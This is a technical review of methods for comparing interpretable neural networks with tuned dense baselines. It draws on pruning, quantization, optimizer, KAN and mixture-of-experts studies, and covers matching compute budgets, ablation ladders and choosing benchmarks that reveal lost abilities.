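For structured pruning, the networks trained from scratch were usually at least as good as the fine-tuned ones, so the weights inherited from the large network seemed to add nothing. The result could depend on the training budget. With another structured method, fine-tuning left a pruned VGG-16 2.67 points below the large network, while training from scratch left it 3.46 points below with equal epochs and 0.51 below with extra epochs. Liu's group suggest that earlier papers reached the opposite conclusion partly because they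 trained their baselines with poor hyperparameters and too little compute. With unstructured pruning on ImageNet, fine-tuning still mostly did better than training from scratch.

But Liu's group had undertuned the pruned networks. Following common practice, they fine-tuned them for 20 epochs at the lowest learning rate used to train the large network. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports a repeat of the ResNet-34 comparison with 90 epochs of fine-tuning and a decaying learning rate, in which the pruned network did better. This wasn't a clean test either, because the scratch scores came from Liu's paper and the pruned network got more training as well as a better schedule. In *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023), Wang, Qin and colleagues count fine-tuning in the compute-matched budget, and they also find that training from scratch mostly matches structured pruning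 when the learning rate is small, but that pruning does better when it is larger.

Wang's group also revived a simple method from 2017, which removes the filters with the smallest weights. With a better fine-tuning schedule, it reached 75.24 percent accuracy on ImageNet at a theoretical speedup of 2.31. Two methods from 2021 had published scores of 75.16 and 75.36 at the same speedup. The training recipes differed, so these scores don't establish which method is best, but they suggest that some of the apparent progress over those years came from better fine-tuning.

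In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared magnitude pruning, which just removes the smallest weights, with two more complex statistical methods on a translation model and an image classifier. They put no limit on tuning for any method and ran over 4,000 experiments. On translation, the complex methods were best at low and moderate sparsity, and magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity. On images, one complex method failed altogether despite hundreds of attempts, while the other at first matched or beat magnitude pruning.

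Gale's group then improved the simple method, magnitude pruning, by leaving the first layer dense, pruning the last layer less, and training for 1.5 times as many steps. The improved version outperformed the elaborate method at all but the highest sparsities, and with 80 percent of its weights removed it scored 76.52 percent, against 76.69 for the dense network. Only magnitude pruning got the extra steps, but this was fair in terms of machine time. The elaborate method took 312 accelerator-hours (9.75 hours on 32 accelerators), whereas magnitude pruning took 100 without the extra steps and would have taken about 150 with them.

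Few pruning papers made comparisons this careful. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) surveyed 81 of them. More than a quarter compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and architecture, and even the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. In the results the survey collected for magnitude pruning on ResNet-50, differences in implementation and fine-tuning mattered nearly as much as the choice of pruning method.

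### Pruning large language models

Two members of Liu's team returned to the question with language models. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama-3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens. They then removed about half its weights, using each of several methods in turn, and retrained each smaller model on another 50 billion tokens. For each method, they also trained the smaller architecture from random weights, once on the 50 billion retraining tokens and once on all 250 billion. They tried five peak learning rates for each experiment.

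When the pruned model and the scratch model were each trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model did better every time. This is the relevant comparison for someone who already has a large model and wants a small one. When the scratch model was trained on 250 billion tokens, the results were mixed. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) and average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

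| Pruning method | Perplexity, pruned | Perplexity, scratch | Accuracy, pruned | Accuracy, scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron, whole layers | 9.41 | 9.01 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Minitron, width | 9.01 | 8.69 | 66.3 | 67.5 |
| FLAP, width | 7.97 | 8.82 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA, layers and width | 8.63 | 8.85 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| Wanda, individual weights | 8.37 | 8.57 | 68.1 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT, individual weights | 8.44 | 8.59 | 67.5 | 66.3 |

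Xu's group conclude that unstructured pruning still outperforms longer training from scratch, which can match or outperform structured pruning. That fits the older results on images, but two of the four structured methods in the table, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, also outperformed longer training from scratch.

The structured comparisons matched tokens but not compute. By the 6ND rule, training the 8-billion-parameter parent and then retraining a 4.5-billion-parameter model takes 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs, while training the smaller model on 250 billion tokens takes only 62 percent as much. With the same compute, the smaller model could have trained on about 406 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that the extra text would lower its loss by about 0.03 nats. That would probably erase Sheared LLaMA's lead of 0.025 nats, but only a third of FLAP's lead of 0.10. The unstructured comparisons don't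 have this problem, because the hardware still multiplies the zeros, so each run takes about as much compute per token as the parent.

The same issue arises if a developer builds an interpretable model by converting a pretrained dense one. The converted model benefits from the original model's training, so comparing it with a dense model trained from scratch on only the tokens used for conversion would hide much of the performance lost to interpretability. A fairer baseline would be the original model, trained further on those same tokens.

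### Recipes made for dense models

Sparse models tend to suffer from the opposite bias. Researchers normally train them with the dense baseline's hyperparameters, which can be far from the best ones for a sparse model (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024, *Sparse maximal update parameterization*).

Each output of a layer is a sum over its incoming connections. If a designer randomly deletes all but one connection in 128, the variance of that sum falls by a factor of 128 and its typical size by √128, or about 11. After many layers the signal nearly vanishes. The designer can correct this by making the initial weights about 11 times larger. The learning rate also has to rise, by the full factor of 128, because the changes to a unit's weights mostly push its output in the same direction and their effects add up in proportion to the number of connections.

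Dey and colleagues tested these corrections on models with 610 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At 99.2 percent sparsity, where one weight in 128 is nonzero, the corrected recipe gave an 11.9 percent lower loss than the standard recipe with dense hyperparameters. Lowering a dense model's loss by about that much, from 3.4 to 3.0, takes five to six times the compute, calculated with Hoffmann's constants. A researcher who kept the dense hyperparameters would mistake that whole difference for an effect of sparsity. In separate tests where the standard recipe got its best learning rate at every sparsity, the corrected recipe was only 0.8 percent better on average, so an ordinary learning-rate sweep probably removes most of the difference.

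In another test, Dey's group made networks wider and sparser while keeping the number of nonzero weights roughly constant. This seemed to help a lot under standard settings, as pruning researchers had often found. But the dense baseline also improved significantly when the group corrected the learning rates, so part of the apparent benefit of sparsity had come from a weak baseline.

These corrections assume that the designer picks the zeros at random and never moves them. Gao and colleagues keep whichever weights are currently largest, so their zeros are neither random nor fixed. Dey's group tried their rule on a similar method, gradual magnitude pruning, and found that it overcorrected. The best learning rate fell as sparsity increased, whereas under the standard recipe it rose. No known formula gives the right learning rate for models like Gao's, so anyone measuring how much performance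 they lose by being interpretable has to sweep the learning rate again at each sparsity.

### How much compute good tuning saves

Research on optimizers, the rules that convert gradients into weight changes, gives the clearest estimate of how much an untuned baseline matters. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains models 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these papers used AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a 100-million-parameter model, raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

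They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers. Starting from published settings, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a change if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003 nats, repeating this until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and training tokens. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted, which meant four for AdamW but only the learning rate for a newer optimizer called Muon. They then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for a 1.2-billion-parameter model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at that size, and the loss with the predicted settings was within 0.003 nats of the best found.

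No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW baseline. The best optimizers' speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, where they no longer improved average benchmark scores. Wen's group also found that using the same settings for every optimizer was unfair, because the best values differed so much. For example, the best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings could also change late in training, when the learning rate falls.

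Even with careful tuning, studies can disagree about which optimizer is best. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues from the same period ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen's group attribute the disagreement largely to batch size, and think the two groups used different batch sizes because they had different hardware. The measured performance gap between an interpretable model and its dense baseline may similarly hold only for the batch sizes and hardware in the experiment.

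Improvements reported in architecture research have also failed to replicate. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports that many published changes to the transformer brought no improvement in one shared codebase. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests 20 newer changes. Only two made a statistically reliable difference at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of those made training collapse at 3 billion with all three random seeds. Sharing code and data removes many accidental differences, but these experiments also used a single optimizer recipe for everything. A fixed recipe can favour the baseline, so some of the failed modifications might have worked with their own learning rates.

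### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" (2024) presented KANs as an accurate and interpretable alternative to the ordinary MLP. Each connection in an MLP multiplies its input by one number, while each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve, a spline made of short polynomial pieces. A person can plot these curves and, in a small network, may be able to recognize a sine or a squaring function and write down a formula.

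Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, object that the early comparisons gave the two networks different numbers of parameters or FLOPs. With G intervals and polynomials of degree K, they count G + K + 3 parameters per connection and

9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3

With G and K both equal to 3, a KAN connection has 9 parameters and takes 204 FLOPs, while an MLP connection has 1 parameter and takes 2 FLOPs. So a KAN does about 11 times as much arithmetic as an MLP with the same number of parameters. *PowerMLP* (2024) gives a similar ratio. Matching parameters therefore favours the KAN, while matching FLOPs allows the MLP to be much bigger.

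| Tasks | Equal parameters | Equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 image datasets | MLP ahead on all | MLP ahead on all |
| 2 audio datasets | MLP ahead on both | MLP ahead on both |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | KAN slightly ahead | MLP slightly ahead |
| 8 symbolic formulas | KAN ahead on 7 | KAN ahead on 2, MLP on 1, the rest about level |

The MLP also outperformed the KAN on six of eight general machine-learning datasets and on a second text task. The KAN had a clear advantage in fitting symbolic formulas, but most of that advantage disappeared at equal FLOPs.

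Yu and colleagues then looked for the source of that advantage. They gave an ordinary MLP spline curves as its activation function, the nonlinear step that normally has a fixed shape. The MLP then matched or beat the KAN on every formula. On two other datasets where the KAN had done well, a network with a curve for every connection did about as well as one with a curve only for each input or output. People are supposed to interpret a KAN by reading the curves on its individual connections, but on these tasks the accuracy came from using splines, which a less readable network can do just as well.

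Yu's group did little tuning. They tried only two learning rates and scored each network by its best test accuracy during training, which rewards chance fluctuations. If they ran every combination they list, they tried 96 KAN designs and 24 MLP designs on each image dataset, so the KAN had more chances at a lucky score but still did worse. On the formulas, they tried 48 KAN designs and 24 MLP designs, which may have helped the KAN a little.

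Later results broadly agree. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares MLPs with spline-only KANs on MNIST's handwritten digits. The MLP was more accurate at all four parameter budgets, with accuracies ranging from 87.5 to 98.6 percent, against 54.8 to 97.3 percent for the KAN. On synthetic functions, which network did better depended on the function. Some comparisons are still uneven, however. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), the KANs had roughly 16 times as many parameters as the MLPs, so the scores reflect size as well as architecture.

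### Running the comparison

A fair test trains the interpretable model and the dense baseline with the same codebase, the same tokenizer and the same text in the same order. The researcher tunes both with the same stopping rule, such as Wen's threshold of 0.003 nats, and the same maximum amount of compute. Matching only the number of trials would be unfair to the interpretable model, which usually has extra settings to tune, such as a sparsity schedule or the weight of a concept penalty. If its loss is still improving when tuning reaches the compute limit, the researcher should report that the measured performance gap is probably too large.

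The researcher should sweep the learning rate at every model size and constraint strength, and widen the range if the best value is the highest or lowest one tried. Xu's group picked learning rates by the training loss early in each run. This takes little compute, but Wen's results suggest it can pick the wrong one, so it is safer to finish the small runs and extrapolate the best learning rate to the large ones. The researcher should make these choices on validation data and keep the test data for the final comparison.

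The next step is an ablation ladder, a series of runs that add one difference at a time. Interpretable models usually differ from dense ones in more ways than the constraint. Gao's weight-sparse models, for example, also have sparse activations (one in four is nonzero) and the dense next-token table. A ladder for such a model could have five rungs, all with the same dimensions and number of tokens, each with its own learning-rate sweep.

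| Run | Weights | Activations | Next-token table and other additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dense | Dense | No |
| B | Dense | Dense | Yes |
| C | Dense | Sparse | Yes |
| D | Sparse | Dense | Yes |
| E | Sparse | Sparse | Yes |

The loss of E minus that of B is the gap caused by the two constraints together. C minus B gives the gap from activation sparsity alone, and D minus B gives the gap from weight sparsity alone. If these two gaps don't add up to the combined one, the constraints interact, and neither effect can be given as a single number. B minus A measures how much the additions help a dense model. Comparing E with A would let a helpful addition, such as the table, hide part of the gap the constraints cause. For a concept bottleneck, run B would keep the extra layer and its parameters but drop the concept labels and anything that forces predictions through them.

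Run A should also have a smaller counterpart. A large dense baseline measures how much capability the constraint takes away, and a small one tests whether the interpretable model is any better than a smaller dense model. Blalock's group found that pruned networks sometimes beat the original network but rarely beat a better architecture of similar size. The small model should get extra training tokens, as Liu's small networks did, and the researcher should try more than one shape. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly more accurate than the best KAN but much larger, so the researchers also tested smaller MLPs. The best of these kept all 11 hidden layers, so shrinking the baseline by removing layers would have understated how well a small MLP can perform.

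The small dense model can also help check what the constraint achieves. Gao's group compared sparse and dense models with about the same loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. The baseline runs can supply a dense model with the right loss for such a comparison.

### Scores copied from other groups' models

Published scores for dense models can't isolate the effect of the interpretability constraint, because differences in data, tuning and test code can be as large as the effects under study. Steerling-8B's developers used such scores for its benchmark comparison, which takes less compute than training a dense baseline. For example, when Liu's group retrained an unpruned ResNet-50, it scored 76.13 percent, while an earlier pruning paper had reported 75.15 for the same architecture. They suspect the software framework partly explains the gap. Published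 compute figures are unreliable too. Blalock's group found papers that gave AlexNet's compute as 371, 724 and 1,500 million FLOPs.

Reporting each model's change from its own baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Blalock's group trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates and pruned both with two methods, a global one that ranks weights across the whole network and a layer-by-layer one that ranks them within each layer. When both methods pruned the same copy, the layer-by-layer method never beat the global one. But its accuracy drop on the second copy was smaller than the global method's drop on the first. Comparing two papers that started from different copies could therefore favor the wrong method, even if both papers measured the change correctly.

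Scores copied from published papers are still useful for checking one's own baseline. If a new dense model does much worse than published models trained with similar compute and data, it probably needs more tuning, and any performance gap measured against it is likely to be too small.

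## Choosing tasks that can reveal a lost ability

A researcher who matches budgets and tunes the dense baseline can still miss most of the performance lost to interpretability by testing the models on the wrong tasks. Much of the evidence comes from research on compression. A pruned or quantized language model usually starts as a copy of a dense one, so when their answers differ, compression is nearly always the reason.

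### How a benchmark can miss a loss

Weak models get much of their score on multiple-choice tests by guessing. As a rough model, suppose a network knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4

The dense model that Mack and colleagues compared with their larger ParityTransformer scored 37.0 percent on HellaSwag, whose questions have four options, so k was about 16 percent. A constraint that destroyed a quarter of this ability would lower k to 12 percent, but the score would fall only to 34.0 percent, a drop that a reader could easily mistake for noise.

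Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) encountered this floor in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, which tested five models under five quantization methods. One of their benchmarks, NoCHA, gives a model a book-length text and two claims about it, one true and one false. The model must label both correctly, so guessing scores 25 percent. The unquantized models averaged only about 30 percent, which left little room for a decline. On tests that required finding a fact in a long text, 4-bit quantization lowered accuracy by up to 16 points.

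The floor can also make damage appear in the wrong place. When the models wrote short biographies, quantization lowered factual accuracy most for famous people, by up to 3.7 points, and less for obscure ones. Mekala's group think accuracy on obscure people was already too low to fall much. A test of rare facts is therefore useful only if the dense model gets a good share of them right.

Scores near the top of the scale can hide a lost ability because both models get almost everything right. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from Liu's pruning team, tested quantized reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The table gives percentage scores for a 32-billion-parameter model in its original 16-bit form and under two 4-bit methods, FlatQuant and MXFP4.

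| Benchmark | 16-bit | FlatQuant | MXFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, primary-school word problems | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.3 |
| MATH-500, mixed mathematics problems | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 65.2 | 59.1 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 54.9 | 54.9 | 33.6 |
| AIME-120, competition mathematics | 61.7 | 57.5 | 35.8 |

Both methods did almost no harm on GSM8K, but MXFP4 cut the model's correct answers on AIME-120 by more than 40 percent. Testing only on GSM8K would have missed this loss.

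Counting errors instead of correct answers makes losses near the ceiling easier to see. Liu's group conclude that quantization hurts more on harder problems, which is true in percentage points. But under FlatQuant, the model's errors grew proportionally more on the easier benchmark. They rose 39 percent on MATH-500, from 18 to 25 out of 500, and 11 percent on AIME-120, from 46 to 51 out of 120. Differences of five or seven questions are also small enough to be partly chance. A score near the ceiling also doesn't guarantee that a model has simpler skills. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that models with over 95 percent on GSM8K scored below 75 percent on basic arithmetic tasks.

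Averages can hide a loss even when every benchmark in them works well. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives an average loss of 1.2 points for its 7-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format. Most of the total loss came from two of the seven benchmarks, a programming test and a mathematics competition. Averaging over models can also hide a loss. Mekala's group found that one popular 4-bit method, BNB-nf4, lowered scores by 6.9 points on average. Llama-3.1 70B lost 32 points, and 59 on a multilingual retrieval test, while Qwen-2.5 72B hardly changed.

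### How a benchmark can exaggerate a loss

All-or-nothing scoring turns small losses into large ones. If a prompt contains n instructions and the model follows each one independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. Lowering p from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the success rate on a five-instruction prompt from 77 to 59 percent.

*ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, compressed models usually kept more of their original score when scored by instruction than when scored by whole prompt. The paper interprets this as a sign that compression damages the coordination of several instructions before it damages the recognition of each one. That may be true, but the formula predicts such a gap anyway. In the example above, the model keeps 95 percent of its score per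 instruction and only 76 percent per prompt, with no change in coordination. The per-prompt score is still the right one for a user who needs every instruction followed.

Answer formats cause a different kind of error. Software for marking GSM8K can either require the number to follow a set phrase or search the whole answer for numbers. The strict rule marks a correct solution wrong if the model omits the phrase. Ning's group found that the flexible rule sometimes picks up a later, irrelevant number from a pruned model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) leaves out one model's score because the software couldn't parse that model's output. Reading a sample of the answers marked wrong takes about an hour and catches most of these errors.

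How a test scores non-answers also matters. In the biography test, Llama-3.1 70B wrote nothing checkable in 29 percent of its 16-bit outputs and 52 percent of its BNB-nf4 outputs. The marking scheme gives such answers zero, and Mekala's group attribute most of the measured decline to them. The increase in evasive answers is a real change, but a reader who saw only the overall score would think the quantized model had become less accurate.

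A benchmark may also depend on the one component the designers constrained. The ParityTransformer has bottlenecks before its MLPs and none before its attention steps. Mack's group note that one well-studied task, working out which of two named people a sentence should end with, relies mostly on attention. A benchmark full of such tasks would probably make the ParityTransformer's performance loss look small, and one that relied on the MLPs would make it look large. In Steerling-8B, the concept bottleneck sits just before the output, so the measured loss depends more on the kind of text. Subjects that its labelled concepts cover badly must go through the unlabelled channel. For both models, the researcher should include tasks that depend on the constrained part and tasks that don't, and report the two groups separately.

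### What pruned networks forget

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether pruning damages image classifiers unevenly. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate its effect from differences between training runs. On ImageNet, average accuracy fell from 76.68 percent to 75.87 percent with half the weights removed, and to 72.60 percent with 90 percent removed.

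Pruning hurt some classes more than others. The change in accuracy differed significantly from the overall change for 170 of the 1,000 classes at 50 percent pruning, and for 637 at 90 percent. The classes that did worse than average lost far more than the others gained. Each test used a 5 percent threshold, so about 50 classes should show a significant difference by chance. The 58 classes that the paper reports for 16-bit storage may therefore well be noise, but 637 is too many for chance to explain.

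Hooker's group also picked out the images for which the most common answer differed between the dense and the pruned networks. At 90 percent pruning, this was a tenth of the test set. Rarity explains only part of the damage, though the group describes it as falling on the "long tail" of uncommon examples. Dense networks got 40 percent of these images right, compared with 77 percent overall. When 85 people examined a sample, they found a wrong or inadequate label on 20 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others. They judged that 44 percent of the affected images and 9 percent of the others required a choice between very similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab. So some of the "forgetting" was a changed answer on images with no clear correct label, and anyone building a test of rare cases should check the labels first.

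Pruning can remove facts from a language model while leaving its loss almost unchanged. In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) pruned the Vicuna chatbots without retraining them. Perplexity barely moved until 45 to 60 percent of the weights were gone. But on trivia questions with no text to consult, performance had fallen by more than 5 percent of its original level under every pruning method by the time 30 to 35 percent of the weights were gone, and it collapsed soon after.

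This can happen because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose one token in 200 is the key word of a fact, and pruning lowers the probability of the correct word from 50 to 5 percent. The model has lost most of its ability to state those facts, but its average loss rises by only ln(10)/200, or 0.012 nats, well within the 1 percent tolerance that Mack's group used to match their models.

The pruned models could still answer questions when Jaiswal's group supplied documents containing the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model stayed within 5 percent of its original score up to about 40 percent sparsity, and the 13-billion-parameter model did so up to about 50 percent. The quality of news summaries also fell little, though it fell more for long articles. Comparing closed-book with open-book questions is a simple way to separate lost knowledge from a lost ability to use it. Ning's group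 found a similar pattern in other models, where pruning reduced detailed knowledge of particular characters more than broad academic knowledge.

Neither group retrained the models after pruning. A network that is sparse during training might learn to store facts in the weights it has, so these results show which abilities to test in a weight-sparse model, but we can't use them to predict how much those abilities will suffer.

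### Answers that change while accuracy stays level

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared the answers of quantized models with those of the original models, question by question. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers "flipped", changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

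For example, suppose a dense and a constrained model each answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Constrained model right | Constrained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model right | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Dense model wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Both models score 70 percent, but on 120 of the 1,000 questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. The constrained model misses about one in twelve of the 700 questions that the dense model got right.

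Whether this matters depends on which questions flipped. Suppose 100 of the questions concern rare facts, and the dense model got 60 of these right. If 40 of the 60 losses fall in this group and only 4 of the gains do, the score on rare facts drops from 60 to 24 percent. The score on the other 900 questions rises from 71 to 75 percent, and the total stays at 700 correct answers. If the flips are spread evenly instead, the constrained model may be just as useful as the dense one.

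Gains and losses can balance even though a changed answer has more ways to be wrong than right. Dutta's group attribute this to the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two options, which is smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering more than 50 subjects, the gap averaged 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones. A small disturbance therefore changes wrong answers more often, and some of them become correct. In one 4-bit format, 13.2 percent of that model's wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of its right ones.

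There is some evidence that flips predict worse writing. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers in a short conversation, most quantized versions of Llama-2 70B scored around 5 percent lower than the original. But some quantized versions of smaller models beat their originals, which Dutta's group attributed to noise in the marking. They call flips "only a warning" that behaviour has changed.

Felicio (2026) measured such changes one token at a time in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the most likely next token changed was close to the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original's and the copy's next-token probabilities. At a total variation of 5 percent, roughly 5 percent of top choices differ. Felicio also warns that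 closeness to the dense model is not the same as good task performance.

That warning applies even more to interpretable models, because most of them are not copies of their baselines. Two dense models trained from different random seeds also disagree. If two models each score 70 percent and their errors are unrelated, they will differ in correctness on 42 percent of answers, so a 12 percent difference could indicate close agreement. The flip count therefore needs a reference point. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressing a small decision model, gets one by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and input orders. For an interpretable architecture, the equivalent is to train a second dense baseline with a new seed and count the flips between the two dense models. If the interpretable model and its baseline differ by more flips than that, or if the losses cluster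 in one subject, that is evidence that the constraint has an effect.

### Long problems and long contexts

A model that makes one extra mistake in a hundred steps will rarely fail a two-step problem, but it will often fail a long one. Long tasks are therefore good for detecting lost ability, and quantized models have now been tested on many of them.

Mild quantization lowers scores only slightly. For every model in the main comparison by Liu and colleagues, the best 8-bit method lowered the average score by less than 1 point, on tests that included competition mathematics and programming. Storing only the weights in 4 bits lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 0.8 points. *K2-Horizon*'s 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.6 in an 8-bit format and 89.5 without it. These results are more convincing than a good score on GSM8K would be, because several of the tests left plenty of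 room for scores to fall. But *K2-Horizon* cautions that its short-context benchmarks don't establish accuracy at the longest context the models accept.

Long inputs expose weaknesses in 4-bit models. Mekala's group measured average retrieval losses of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens of input, and losses were often larger in languages other than English. The 8-bit models stayed within about 1 point of the original overall.

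Harsher quantization also changes how a model reasons. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, reduced the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to 3 bits. With one method, the model's score on MATH-500 fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent, and its average chain of thought grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens. With a different 3-bit method, the model scored 71.6 percent, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4 points on average under the first method.

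Lotfi's group then sorted the small model's mistakes, using GPT-5 as a judge after checking it against human labels. In 139 of 265 failures, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. The original model had done this only 19 times. Making words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less likely cut these errors by up to 58 percent without retraining. Some of the apparent loss of mathematical ability was therefore a failure to stop, but some was real, because the number of other errors also rose, from 53 to 126.

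An interpretable model could have the same problem, so it makes sense to record answer length as well as accuracy. Longer answers run into token limits and take more compute to produce. If an interpretable model needs 1.2 times the compute per token and writes 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same score, its serving multiplier is 1.8.

### Equal loss, unequal skills

Compression studies compare a model with its own damaged copy. Studies of MoEs compare models trained separately, and they suggest that models with the same loss can still differ in some skills. The main finding of *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) is that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that among models with identical training loss, those that used more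 compute per token reasoned better. Memorization improved with more total parameters, while reasoning did best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters.

A plausible explanation is that extra experts give a model more room to store facts without giving it more computation on each token. Some tokens are hard to predict without knowing a fact, and others are hard to predict without several steps of inference. The loss averages over all tokens, so an MoE can make up for weaker reasoning with better recall.

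Interpretability constraints could hurt recall more than reasoning, or the reverse. A weight-sparse model has few nonzero weights in which to store facts, so its recall will probably suffer first. A modular design with many parameters but little computation per token may reason poorly, as the MoE does. These are guesses, but they are easy to test, so a loss-matched comparison should include at least one recall test and one reasoning test.

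The ParityTransformer results contain a small example. The version trained with extra objectives had a loss only 0.014 nats higher than the dense baseline's and scored slightly better on HellaSwag, 37.6 against 37.0 percent. But on LAMBADA it scored 26.4 percent against the baseline's 29.3, about a tenth fewer correct answers. The version without the extra objectives scored 31.1 percent on LAMBADA. So the result that ParityTransformers match the dense model on every measure doesn't extend to the version trained with those objectives, whose features the group mostly studied.

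Even the loss depends on the choice of text. The smaller two-level ParityTransformer was 0.023 nats worse than its baseline on held-out text from its training source, a collection of educational web pages. On the Pile, a more varied collection, it was 0.073 nats better, with a perplexity of 24.57 against the baseline's 26.43. It was trained on over nine times as many tokens as the baseline, which may have helped it on unfamiliar text.

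### A task set for interpretable models

No standard set exists, but the evidence above points to the abilities worth covering.

| Ability | Suitable test | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Factual questions, with and without a document to consult | Score common and rare facts separately |
| Multi-step reasoning | Mathematics or code at several levels of difficulty | Record answer length and unfinished answers |
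| In-context learning | A new task explained by a few examples in the prompt | Vary the number of examples |
| Long context | Retrieval and reasoning at several input lengths | Include lengths near the model's limit |
| Rare cases | Uncommon names, languages and subjects | Check the labels, and that the dense model can do them |
| Consistency | Repeated tries and reworded questions | Report success on every try as well as the average |
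| Further training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data | Tune the learning rate separately for each model |

Averaging over these rows would bring back the cancellation problem, so the researcher should report each one. The knowledge rows also can't replace the reasoning rows. *Inference for Reasoning Models* measured a loss of 1.3 points on MMLU and 3.8 on GSM8K for the same 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B. It warns against approving a compressed model for mathematics or code based on a good score on one knowledge test.

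Consistency needs its own row because common sampling methods can hide its loss. Programming benchmarks often report pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 tries. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always pass, but so will one that solves it one time in twenty. Ning's group found that compressed models could still produce some working programs through repeated sampling after their first attempts had got worse. Requiring success on every try is much stricter. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, and its errors are independent, it will get all ten of ten tries right on only about 74 percent of the questions.

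Further training matters because few people use a language model straight after pretraining. Liu's group found that QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120 with 3-bit weights, while a model of the same size trained on another model's answers lost 10. This result covers only one pair of models and concerns compression after reinforcement learning. To find out whether an interpretable model would learn as much from such training as a dense one, the researcher would have to train both this way and compare the gains.

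Before testing the interpretable model, it is worth running the whole set of tasks on two dense models, one trained with perhaps four times the compute of the other. If both models score about the same on a task, that task probably can't detect a compute multiplier of four for the interpretable model either. The researcher should drop it or replace it with an easier or harder version. Choosing the tasks at this stage also keeps the researcher from favouring ones on which the interpretable model does well.

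Researchers have run few of these tests on published interpretable models. Gao and colleagues studied their weight-sparse models on simple hand-crafted tasks. They report difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while preserving interpretability, and a model of that size would score near chance on most of the benchmarks above. Kerce and Fox reported no downstream results for the Dual-Stream Transformer. The published capability tests of the ParityTransformer are HellaSwag, LAMBADA and perplexity on the Pile, which use short passages and involve no long reasoning or repeated tries.

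Steerling-8B is the best candidate for a full evaluation because it is large enough for ordinary benchmarks and because Madsen and colleagues trained it further on code and mathematics and then post-trained it. But their main comparison with other models averages over different skills, so a shortfall of 10 percent could mean that the model is slightly weaker at everything or much weaker at a few things.

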